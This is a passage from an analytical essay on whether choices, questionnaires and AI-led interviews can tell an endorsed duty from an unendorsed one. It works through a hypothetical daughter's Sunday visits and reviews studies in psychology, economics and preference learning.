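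Lena needs only norms that work in her family, not ones that could conquer the world. The warning about Albert doesn't help her much either, because she won't go to prison or lose the trust of strangers if she stops visiting. Most of the harm would be to her father. On Wentworth's account, she has a reason to keep the norm only if she cares how he is, and Wentworth would presumably expect most daughters to care.

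*In Defense of Goodness* (Demski, 2025) accepts the distinction between goodness and values but objects to discarding goodness. Abram Demski argues that one person's values are already a compromise. The brain may contain several learning systems that respond to different rewards, and people deliberately shape what they yearn for, as when they avoid heroin even though they expect to enjoy it. Groups need compromises too, and Demski thinks the word "good" is for reaching them. "X is good" often starts as somebody's preference, but saying it, unlike saying "I like X," invites objections from people with other preferences. By disagreeing this way, a group works out what to pursue together. Demski thinks that when two groups come into conflict, they should try to bargain their way to a larger group.

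Wentworth replied that Demski is largely right about the brain, and that a word for the result of fair bargaining would be useful. But he thinks no such bargaining takes place at the scale of a society, where claims about goodness succeed by spreading, even when that is bad for everyone involved. Wei Dai raised a separate problem with Demski's wish to describe the bargaining as discovering what is good. If goodness is whatever the bargaining produces, a person who doubles her wealth changes what is good, because she gains bargaining power.

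Wentworth's account seems plausible for moral outrage on social media, and Demski's for smaller groups. Lena, her brother and their father could agree that she comes on Sundays and her brother on Wednesdays. But she learned the duty in the back seat when she was seven and had no bargaining power, from adults it suited. If the family discussed it tomorrow and she freely agreed to the same Sundays, she might feel just as bound as before, but she would have endorsed the duty.

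### Duty and choice in different cultures

The contrast between duties and wants may seem more natural in some cultures than in others. Joan Miller, Rekha Das and Sharmista Chakravarthy (2011), in *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency*, compared how Americans and Indians think about helping family and friends. When others strongly expected the help, Americans associated it with less satisfaction and less sense of choice, while Indians still associated it with satisfaction and choice. A sense of duty was also associated with satisfaction and choice in the Indian sample, but not in the American one. The Indian results are evidence that a duty can also be something a person wants.

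Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *A Sense of Obligation*, which compares people of Confucian heritage with people of Western European heritage. In their first study, 529 participants judged other people who acted either from obligation or from their own choice. Western participants viewed those who acted from obligation less favorably than Confucian-heritage participants did. The other two studies asked people about their own motives, using daily diaries (200 people) and a sample of everyday situations (244 people). Participants of Confucian heritage saw more agreement between what they felt obligated to do and what they chose to do, and they felt more positive about obligation. Acting by choice was associated with positive emotions in both groups.

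One weakness of the study of judgments is that its attention check, meant to catch people who weren't reading the questions, excluded 80 Chinese participants but only 11 Western ones. This left a more select group of Chinese participants. People who follow a questionnaire's instructions closely enough to pass such a check may also view acting from obligation more favorably. If so, the exclusions made the cultural difference look larger than it is. But they could also have made it look smaller, if the people who failed were tired or confused by the wording. This matters less for the question about Lena, because the evidence about people's own motives comes from the diaries and the everyday situations.

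In *The joy of obligation*, Buchtel (2020) replies to Tomasello, who describes obligation as a pressure that "we" put on "me." Buchtel asks whether it is more distinctively human to feel coerced into moral obligations or to enjoy them, and argues that Confucian heritage culture makes meeting them more satisfying. Someone could feel the pressure Tomasello describes and also enjoy meeting the obligation.

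Hartanto, Lau and Yong (2020), in *Culture moderates the link between perceived obligation and biological health risk*, used data on 1,054 middle-aged and older Americans and 382 Japanese adults from the Tokyo area. Participants rated statements such as "I feel obligated to drop plans when members of my family seem very troubled," and said how readily they let go of goals that don't work out. The researchers combined blood pressure, cholesterol and two markers of inflammation into one score for health risk.

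The average sense of obligation to family and close friends was nearly identical in the two countries, at 5.04 and 5.02 on a seven-point scale, but its relationship to health differed. Among people who let go of goals easily, a stronger sense of obligation went with lower health risk in the United States (a slope of −0.10) and higher risk in Japan (0.20). Hartanto and colleagues conclude that disengaging from obligations goes with better health for Americans and worse health for Japanese people because Americans value personal control while Japanese culture puts more weight on harmony with others.

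That goes further than the data, because the researchers never measured whether anyone dropped an obligation. Their scale covers goals in general, and several of its items are about not brooding over failure, so the American result might mean only that people with strong obligations do better if they don't brood. The researchers had also predicted that among people who rarely let go of goals, stronger obligation would be associated with worse health in America and better health in Japan, but they found no significant association in either country. For obligations to the wider community, the three-way interaction between obligation, culture and letting go wasn't significant. All the data came from a single period, so poor health could have affected the answers. Hartanto and colleagues also urge caution. The study is weak evidence that duties harm Americans or protect Japanese people, but it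 suggests that people who feel equally strong obligations can have quite different lives.

Self-determination theorists answer this by distinguishing autonomy from independence, as they always have. In their theory, a person who endorses a duty acts autonomously when she fulfills it. Lena 2 counts as autonomous, and so does an Indian son who helps his parents because he believes in it. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) supported this with a study of 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, people with more autonomous reasons for following cultural practices tended to have higher well-being.

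This answer defends the theory better than it defends the questionnaires. A son who says he helps because he is "supposed to" may fully endorse that duty, but the standard scales would count his motive as controlled. People in Ohio may say this out of resentment more often than people in Delhi do. If so, a preference learner that treated duty language as a sign of pressure would make more mistakes about some cultures than about others.

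### Feeling bound and endorsing

A duty can be something a person wants in more than one sense. Lena 2 wants to visit in the sense that she judges it better than staying home. If the soup improved, she could also come to enjoy the visits while still feeling just as bound. Feeling bound and endorsing the duty are separate dimensions, which the Relative Autonomy Index obscures by combining motives into a single score.

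| | Endorses the duty | Has not considered it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feels bound** | Lena 2 | Lena 4 | Lena 3 |
| **Doesn't feel bound** | The man who knows he should report his betting income | Lena 1 | Lena 3, if her guilt ever fades |

Lena 1's place in the table is partly a guess. She feels no pressure to visit, but she might still believe that daughters ought to, in which case she belongs in the column for people who endorse the duty. She has probably never had a reason to ask herself whether they should. The table also simplifies by recording only yes or no, though feelings come in degrees and endorsement may be partial.

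Feeling a duty and endorsing it are separate dimensions, but they can be related. People may come to endorse a duty because they feel bound by it, or feel more strongly bound once they have decided it is right. The results from India and from people of Confucian heritage suggest that duty and choice go together more closely in some cultures than in others, although these results concern satisfaction and a sense of choice, which are close to endorsement but don't require reflection. A learner therefore can't use one rule for everybody to infer how much a person endorses a duty from how bound she feels.

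A person's feeling of obligation and her belief about whether she has a duty can also change at different times. Lena 3 might get over her guilt in therapy and still think she has no duty to visit her father. Or he might fall ill, and she might decide that she ought to visit, while feeling just as guilty as before. In the second case her behavior wouldn't change, because she was already visiting him.

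## What choices alone reveal

Lena 3's calendar wouldn't show such a change of mind. The economist Amartya Sen raised a broader version of this problem in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that what people choose can differ from what serves their own welfare, so an economist can't infer one from the other.

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace Sen's argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A self-interested person pursues her own welfare, which depends only on what she enjoys. A sympathetic person's welfare is also affected by someone else's, so she feels better when he does. A committed person will choose an action even when she expects that another would leave her better off.

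Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Sen explains that the first boy would have taken the small apple out of commitment (presumably to good manners). If he had been acting from sympathy, he would have lost nothing when the other boy took the large one. We can infer his motive from his annoyance, but we couldn't have inferred it from his choice alone.

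Lena 2 is the Lena who acts from commitment, although a visit may also leave her better off than a free Sunday would, because she would feel guilty at home. For Sen, an act can come from commitment even if it happens to be best for the person, as long as she would still do it in some situation where it wasn't. Lena 2 would go even if she could be sure of a pleasant, guilt-free day at home, and Lena 3 wouldn't. But neither of them has ever had such a day, so none of the 52 weeks in the record tests the difference.

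*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage in which Sen complained that economists give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe his interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do, and his actual choices. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool." A reward function that a machine fits to what Lena does on Sundays is expected to describe the same four things.

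### Three explanations of the same Sundays

In the standard model, Lena's 48 visits and four absences imply that she values lunch about 2.5 units more than staying home. At least three explanations fit this difference. She may find lunch rewarding. She may be indifferent to lunch but feel guilty when she misses it. Or she may prefer staying home by 1 unit but follow a rule that allows only a few absences a year. A modeller can represent such a rule by subtracting a penalty from the value of each absence and raising the penalty until the number of absences falls to the limit, which here takes a penalty of 3.5 units.

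| Explanation | Lunch | Home | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for going | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Penalty for refusing | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Constraint on absences | 0 | 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 | 2.5 |

All three predict odds of 12 to 1, so another ten years of similar Sundays wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But they differ on how Lena would feel if her Sundays changed, which would be useful information for her assistant. She would be sorry to lose her Sundays with her father if the first is right, but glad of anything that relaxed the rule if the third is.

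### Values or irrationality?

In each of these explanations, Lena acts sensibly on whatever moves her, apart from some randomness. Lena 3 might disagree. She could say that guilt gets her to do something she doesn't value, the way a sales trick gets people to buy things they don't want. Her guilt would then belong in a description of how she fails to act on her values, not in her reward function.

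Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior can't settle where it belongs. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward function, and $p$ is her "planner," which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, her policy $\pi = p(R)$. They generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation in the model. Many pairs still fit, including some absurd ones:

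- $(p_\pi, 0)$: Lena wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same behavior whatever she wanted.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: Lena wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: Lena wants to do anything except what she does, and she reliably picks the worst option by her own standards.

For any reward function, some planner turns it into the person's actual behavior. An assistant that guesses the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. By this theorem, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

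Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, the paper argues that this preference doesn't help here. It measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

1. Any pair that fits is enough to generate Lena's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.
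2. Each absurd pair needs only a description of her behavior and a few extra lines of code, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A sensible pair must also specify where she falls short of her values and by how much. People's biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
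4. So a preference for simplicity favors the absurd pairs over the sensible one.

Simplicity isn't even enough to distinguish a sensible account of someone's preferences and how she acts on them from its opposite. If Lena loves seeing her father and mostly acts on it, a Lena who hates seeing him and acts against her wishes to the same extent would behave identically, and her description would be only slightly longer.

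The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen pair short. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with arguments about the complexity of human judgment, so someone might still find a simple theory of human irrationality. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on that step, and it is already a problem for an assistant deciding whether to book the train.

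People guess each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't get from observation, called normative assumptions. One example would be the assumption that guilt a person disowns is a bias. Watson could accept it, because he thinks disowned guilt isn't part of what a person values. An economist who defines preferences by choice would reject it. A designer can build the assumption into Lena's assistant, but the assistant couldn't have learned it from her calendar.

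### Changing the situation

Later work shows how much a learner can recover if it does assume a model of rationality. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch studied the usual assumption that people choose better options more often, with a known amount of randomness. With the randomness set to a standard level, every reward function that fits the behavior has the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

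Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ the weight on the future. The function $v$ measures how good it is to be in each situation, and any $v$ is consistent with the same behavior. The first two explanations of Lena's Sundays differ in $v$. If we ignore later consequences, having to choose between lunch and home is worth about 2.6 to her when lunch is a reward, but only about 0.1 when staying home carries a penalty. We can't tell which value is right from the choices she makes once Sunday has arrived.

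Cao and colleagues also proved that a learner can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, by watching the same person in two environments where her rewards are the same but the consequences of her actions are sufficiently different. Watching her in a different environment therefore helps more than watching her longer in the same one. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they assume a particular planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. The assumed planner also has to be fairly accurate, since Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have found that small errors in the model of how people choose can cause large errors in the rewards a learner infers.

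Inverse constraint learning addresses the third explanation, that a rule limits what Lena does. In an early version, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry started with a known reward function and looked for things the person never did, even though the reward function made them likely. If a driver who wants the shortest route keeps going around a park, perhaps she isn't allowed to drive through it. Similarly, an assistant might know from Lena's Saturdays that she loves hiking, notice that she never hikes on Sundays, and infer a rule against it.

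The method relies on knowing the reward. If Lena's knees just need a rest after Saturday's hike, there is no rule to infer. In 2023, Konwoo Kim, Gokul Swamy and colleagues pointed out another problem: a learner that studies a single task tends to forbid everything the person didn't do. They looked for constraints that hold across several tasks. This would help with Lena, since one rule that keeps her from hikes, brunches and weekend trips is more plausible than three unrelated dislikes. But the learner would infer the same constraint whether she had adopted the rule herself, like one of Bratman's policies, or couldn't get rid of it.

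### An exit option

An exit option is useful because it lets a person choose whether to face the duty at all. Suppose giving to a charity costs 20. Person A values giving at 25. Person B values it at 12 and would suffer guilt worth 15 if she refused. Either can avoid the request by accepting an inconvenience worth 1, such as a longer route home.

| | Gives | Refuses | Avoids the request |
|---|---|---|---|
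| Person A | 25 − 20 = 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Person B | 12 − 20 = −8 | −15 | −1 |

If someone asks them, A and B both give. If they can avoid the request, A stays and B leaves. B would pay up to 8 to leave, so raising the price of leaving until she stays would also roughly measure how much the request hurts her.

Choices to leave or stay can be misread in two ways. First, not everyone who leaves is a reluctant giver. Person C also values giving at 12 but would feel guilt worth only 5 if she refused. She refuses when asked, because −5 is better than −8, and she too would accept a loss of 1 to avoid the request. Second, some reluctant givers stay. If B would feel guilt worth 10 about dodging the request, leaving would put her at −11, so she would stay and give, just like A. Offering an exit therefore reveals a felt obligation to give only if the person doesn't also feel obliged to stay.

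### Paying to avoid a request

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, offered people almost exactly this choice using the dictator game, in which one person splits a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Forty students each decided how to divide $10. The researchers then unexpectedly offered each student $9 instead. If the student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

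Eleven of the 40 accepted, and nine of those had just decided to share. If people cared only about who gets how much money, nobody would have accepted, because a selfish person does better by keeping all $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give away $1.

They might have left to escape the other person's expectations, or just the discomfort of being responsible for the decision. In a second experiment, Dana and colleagues had 21 people play the same game, and nine took the exit. Another 24 played a private version in which the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained extra payment, with a note thanking them for their time. Only one of the 24 took the exit. Across the ordinary games in both experiments, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give something took the exit instead.

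Dana and colleagues suggest a simple model of such people:

$$U = X - m - \alpha\,|l - m|$$

$X$ is the money available, $m$ is the gift, $l$ is what the giver thinks the other person expects, and $\alpha$ is how much she minds falling short of it. Suppose she thinks the stranger expects $5. With $\alpha = 2$, she gives $5 and has a utility of 5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, she keeps all $10, but her discomfort lowers her utility to 7.5. In both cases she would rather leave quietly with $9. This would explain why the size of the planned gift hardly predicted who left.

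The samples were small, and this exit worked only by keeping the other person unaware of the choice. In the private game, 13 of 24 people gave money even though the stranger would never know there had been a choice. Some of them presumably cared about the stranger, but others may have had an internalized norm of sharing, which secrecy does not remove. So an exit that only hid Lena 3's absence from her father might not tempt her.

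DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested the idea with door-to-door fundraising in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. In 2008 their solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to raise money for either a popular local children's hospital or an out-of-state center for hurricane research. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer with a box to check if they didn't want to be disturbed.

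About 41 percent of households opened the door when they had no warning. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9 percent and the flyer with the box by 23 percent. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, perhaps because it helped willing donors to be home as much as it helped reluctant ones to be out. The box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the hurricane center. Almost all the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. If people had only disliked talking to strangers on the doorstep, some of them should have donated by mail or online, but just one household did.

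DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model with both altruism and social pressure. They estimated that refusing a solicitor in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the solicitor was collecting for the hospital, and $1.44 when the solicitor was collecting for the hurricane center. They also estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter.

The evidence that people avoided the door is stronger than the evidence that they gave less. The drop in giving is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only when the two charities are combined. In the raw figures for the hospital, households with the box gave slightly more often (7.9 percent against 6.8), and the drop appears only after adjusting for the day, town and solicitor. The adjustment is reasonable, since not every treatment ran at every time. Because the experiment compares groups of households,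 it can estimate how many donors felt pressured but not whether a particular donor did, which is what Lena's assistant would need to know about Lena.

*Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) reports an experiment with Salvation Army bell ringers outside a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. The ringers stood at the first main door or at both main doors, and either just rang the bell or also looked at shoppers and said "please give today." With a ringer at one door, speaking raised the number of givers by 55 percent and the amount given by 69 percent. Few people avoided ringers who didn't speak. When the ringers spoke, between 25 and 33 percent of the people who would have used the first door went in or out another way.

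Many of the shoppers used a side door by the recycling area, which the researchers hadn't realized shoppers could use. The researchers inferred this from the missing traffic at the main doors, and they had only 16 blocks of time to compare. In 2013 they returned to count shoppers with no bell ringers there and found almost equal traffic in the time slots they had used for each condition, so busy and quiet hours are unlikely to explain the result.

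Most of the avoiders probably wouldn't have given anyway, which makes them more like Person C than Person B. Andreoni and colleagues also doubt that avoiders are callous, and compare them to dieters who stay away from chocolate cake. Being asked arouses empathy, and a person who knows this may keep her distance so that she doesn't give more than she planned. Lena 3 might let her father's call go to voicemail on Friday because hearing his voice would make her want to come, in which case avoiding the call would be a sign that she cares about him.

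How many people avoid a request also depends on how uncomfortable avoiding it is. In a similar experiment in Anchorage, shoppers avoided a solicitor when it was just above freezing but not when it was zero degrees Fahrenheit.

### Welcome excuses

Suppose the railway closes Lena's line for a Sunday, and her assistant mentions a slow bus. Lena 1 takes the bus. Lena 3 stays home, relieved. But Lena 2 might also stay home, especially after a hard week, and be just as relieved, without having changed her mind about the duty. Avoiding a duty shows that the person finds it unpleasant, but not that she rejects it. In the worked example, B's guilt is worth 15 whether or not she thinks she deserves it.

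What Lena does after using the excuse doesn't show whether she is Lena 2 or Lena 3. Either one would phone her father and arrange to come the following week, but Lena 3 would do it out of guilt.

A permanent way out of the visits would be a better test than a single closed railway line. If her brother offered to take over every Sunday, Lena 3 might accept at once, while Lena 2 might want to keep some Sundays because she thinks her father should see his daughter. But Lena 2 might also accept, because her father would have company either way, and Lena 3 might be too ashamed to say yes. The strongest unendorsed duties are the hardest to detect this way, because a person who feels too guilty to accept any way out looks as though she doesn't want one.

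Choices about the motive itself come closest to showing whether a person endorses it. Lena 3 might sign up for therapy to get rid of her guilt about Sundays, and Lena 2 might decline if she thought she would stop visiting without the guilt. The screen-time limits Brown discusses are choices of this kind. But such choices are rare, and Lena 2 could also want therapy simply because guilt is painful. Asking her would be easier, though people's answers also have problems.

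### Values and surface features

Even when a value explains someone's choices, a learner has to distinguish it from everything else those choices have in common. Lena's lunches are always with her father, but they also always fall on a Sunday and include a train ride and soup. If her father could only meet on Saturday mornings, an assistant that had learned the wrong pattern might suggest that she have soup with a colleague on Sunday instead.

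*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make this kind of mistake. The researchers first showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. In every example, a value and a superficial feature went together. For instance, the user might always pick a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose the informal tool that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

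Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the average score was 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to only 0.33. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features.

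A low score isn't necessarily an error, because the examples fit both patterns equally well and some users do care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and call the perfect overlap a worst case. They found that models did well when told which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to be in working out the value from the choices. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores may be out of date.

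A higher score wouldn't necessarily be better for Lena. Ashkinaze and colleagues define deep values using Frankfurt's idea of what people want to want, but their list includes conformity, tradition and several moral duties, and the imaginary users never say whether they endorse any of them. Tradition had the highest score, at 0.51. A model that excelled at this task might infer from 48 Sundays that Lena believes in family tradition. That would be correct for Lena 2, but with Lena 3 the model would start suggesting birthday dinners and Wednesday phone calls, extending a rule she rejects to days that had been free of it.

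## Asking people what they value

Lena 3 could stop the birthday dinners by telling her assistant that she visits out of guilt and doesn't believe she has to. She is unlikely to volunteer this while planning a week, so the assistant would have to ask. The wording would matter a lot, since all four Lenas would say yes to "Is family important to you?" Some researchers have tried to write questions that draw more revealing answers, and several now use language models to ask them.

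### An interview by a language model

Moral Graph Elicitation is one elaborate attempt to ask people what they value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) to decide how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, but its first half is an interview about a single person's values.

They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it connects the choice to something she cherishes.

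Klingefjord and colleagues define a person's values by the criteria she attends to when she chooses. They call a criterion constitutive if she considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive criteria that she often uses together in the same kind of choice. This definition separates the different values that a vague word like "honesty" can cover. One person who values honesty may attend to the limits of her evidence, and another to whether her words feel true to who she is.

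The procedure goes as follows.

1. A participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from somebody curious about the weapons that rioters carried on January 6. The participant says what the chatbot should consider in its answer.
2. GPT-4 interviews her. It usually asks what she pays attention to when she chooses by the value she has in mind. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to enable. If she gets stuck, it can ask for a story from her own life, or about someone she admires.
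3. GPT-4 checks that her criteria are constitutive and not merely instrumental.
4. It turns them into a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which she can edit until she is satisfied. If another participant's card seems to express the same value, she sees that one and says how well it fits.
5. GPT-4 writes stories in which somebody moves from one value to another. The participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
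6. When most participants agree that the person did, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The resulting network is the moral graph.

A person becomes "wiser" in this sense only if their new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against other important things, so that they no longer need the old one. Participants thought a parent became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity produces it more effectively. They didn't say the same about moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which is a different good.

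Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a value card. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterward, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value's position was fair, whether or not others had voted a different value wiser. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. Two comparison groups of 300 people voted on short written statements instead and gave lower ratings on every relevant question.

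These are good results for fifteen minutes spent on subjects like abortion, but they measure satisfaction rather than endorsement. One survey question was whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Lena 4 would say yes to a card called "Being There for Family," because it has never occurred to her to say anything else. To find out whether people endorsed their cards, the researchers would have needed to give them reasons for doubt, or at least ask again a month later.

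### Would the interview catch an unendorsed duty?

The check in step 3 would probably stop Lena 3. She has already thought about the visits, so if GPT-4 asked whether attending to her duty was part of living well, she could say no. The check might even catch her guilt if she described it openly ("I think about how bad I'll feel"), since going to lunch to avoid feeling bad is instrumental.

The check separates ends from means, but it wouldn't stop Lena 4, because an unexamined duty can feel exactly like an end. She would sincerely say that being a good daughter is part of living well, even if an hour's thought would change her mind. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that their cards are hard to fake because people learn what to attend to only by regularly living by a value. This offers some protection against a value picked up from a speech last week, but none against a duty Lena has performed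 on 48 Sundays in a year, because she knows precisely what a dutiful daughter notices.

Asking what good thing a rule enables helps Lena more. She might answer that her father isn't alone, and the card would then list signs that he has company and wouldn't mention Sundays. An assistant could act on that card in other ways, such as helping her brother come more often. But the question assumes the rule enables something good. If the rule mostly keeps Lena from being talked about like her uncle, she may still give a nicer reason because GPT-4 asked for one.

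Klingefjord and colleagues publish a full interview with a woman who first answered that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. She said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both. Her card, "Religious Adherence," lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, but also the consequences of *not* adhering to religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a different religion. GPT-4 replied that the card was only about her own values. After she objected again, it accepted a yes that still included her condition.

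She may well endorse everything on the card, since she describes changing her mind over a long time. But someone with an external or introjected motive would also pay attention to the consequences of disobeying, and GPT-4 never asked her a question that could distinguish such a motive from endorsement.

The votes in steps 5 and 6 give Lena another chance to question her duty to visit. She might read about a daughter who stopped keeping to a schedule and started noticing how her father was, recognize herself, and begin to have doubts. But GPT-4 writes these stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. The result also depends on the majority, so in a town where nearly everyone thinks daughters should visit, the duty could end up at the top of the graph whatever Lena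 would conclude about it.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, by Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe and others, makes a broader case for interviews of this kind. It argues that preference orderings leave out people's reasons, so they mix values with social pressure. Economists have tried to separate the two, for example by excluding choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. But somebody has to decide which conditions are ancillary, and a preference ordering provides no basis for that decision. Asking people to compare more options wouldn't avoid the problem, because the possible comparisons are endless and the questioner needs some theory of value to choose among them.

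Free text has the same problem. When someone types "Family Values," she may be announcing which political side she is on or summarizing detailed views about child welfare.

Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. They describe four kinds of restriction, which would treat Lena's duty quite differently.

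| Restriction | How it works | Effect on "visit Dad every Sunday" |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or format | Accept only criteria that are part of living well, which excludes "acquiring wealth" | Lena 2 keeps it, Lena 3 drops it, Lena 4 probably keeps it |
| Connection to practice | Accept a norm only if a community really follows or accepts it, and a value only if it comes from facing moral situations | It passes for everyone, because her town accepts the norm |
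| Basic fitness | Accept considerations that hold up across people and situations, or rules that people can justify to one another | It probably passes for everyone, at least as "look after your parents" |
| Improvement | Accept a value only if it improves on another, for instance by correcting an omission | It depends on what Lena concludes when she compares the two |

The restrictions in the middle rows depend on the norm, not on Lena's attitude to it. They may work well against clickbait and compulsive scrolling. But Edelman and colleagues give responsibility and keeping promises as examples of what a model should recognize as legitimate, so the restrictions would let a family duty through, including in Lena 3's case.

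The last row is more promising because it follows a person's own reasoning. Lena 4 might replace "go every Sunday" with "make sure he has company and hears from me," and feel that this was the point of the old rule. But she has to make the comparison herself. Having a model predict the result is a different method with its own problems.

In a table comparing the approaches, Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "Still mostly theoretical," depend on collaboration across disciplines, and have few existing implementations. Their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation.

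### Actual and ideal preferences

Other researchers have changed the question without adopting a theory of value. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues showed 898 people social media posts of 52 news articles. For each article, they asked "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from how likely people were to read or save the other 42.

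In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose predicted actual and ideal choices were different articles. The results are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
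|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but valued them more. In the training data, the ideal model's article scored only about 4 points lower out of 100 on actual wanting than the other model's pick, and about 15 points higher on ideal wanting. The loss in actual wanting could be much larger when people are choosing how to spend a whole Sunday.

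The phrase "ideally want" seems to refer to what people would like to want, which is close to Higgins's ideal self. But the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, and many people feel that they *should* read about their finances. Khambatta and colleagues didn't ask a separate question about "should," so their ideal ratings may combine aspiration and duty in unknown proportions. The benefits don't show how much of each the ratings contain, because people can also feel that their time was well spent after doing a chore out of guilt.

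Lena 3 would have trouble with the question. She might rate lunch low because her ideal Sunday is a hike, or high because an ideal daughter would want to go. She might also say that ideally her father would live next door.

### Reflection with a machine

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a method for helping people work out their criteria as they go. In the first study, 21 participants taught a system what counts as respectful behavior in a simple simulation, where one agent picks apples on a grid shared with three others. Each participant commented on a few varied examples. The system then used a language model to guess which features the participant was relying on, suggest others, and ask whether they mattered.

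Next, the system looked for the example it was least sure about, using

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful." If it gives 0.9 and 0.1, its uncertainty is 0.2. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty is 0.9, and it asks the participant about that example.

Participants then labeled 50 new scenarios themselves. The system matched their labels with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective conversation. This measure weights both labels equally, so guessing would score 50 percent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The system's accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 53 percent without the conversation, but the difference was only borderline significant. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's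 labels reached 79 percent in this study, although they needed five times as many examples.

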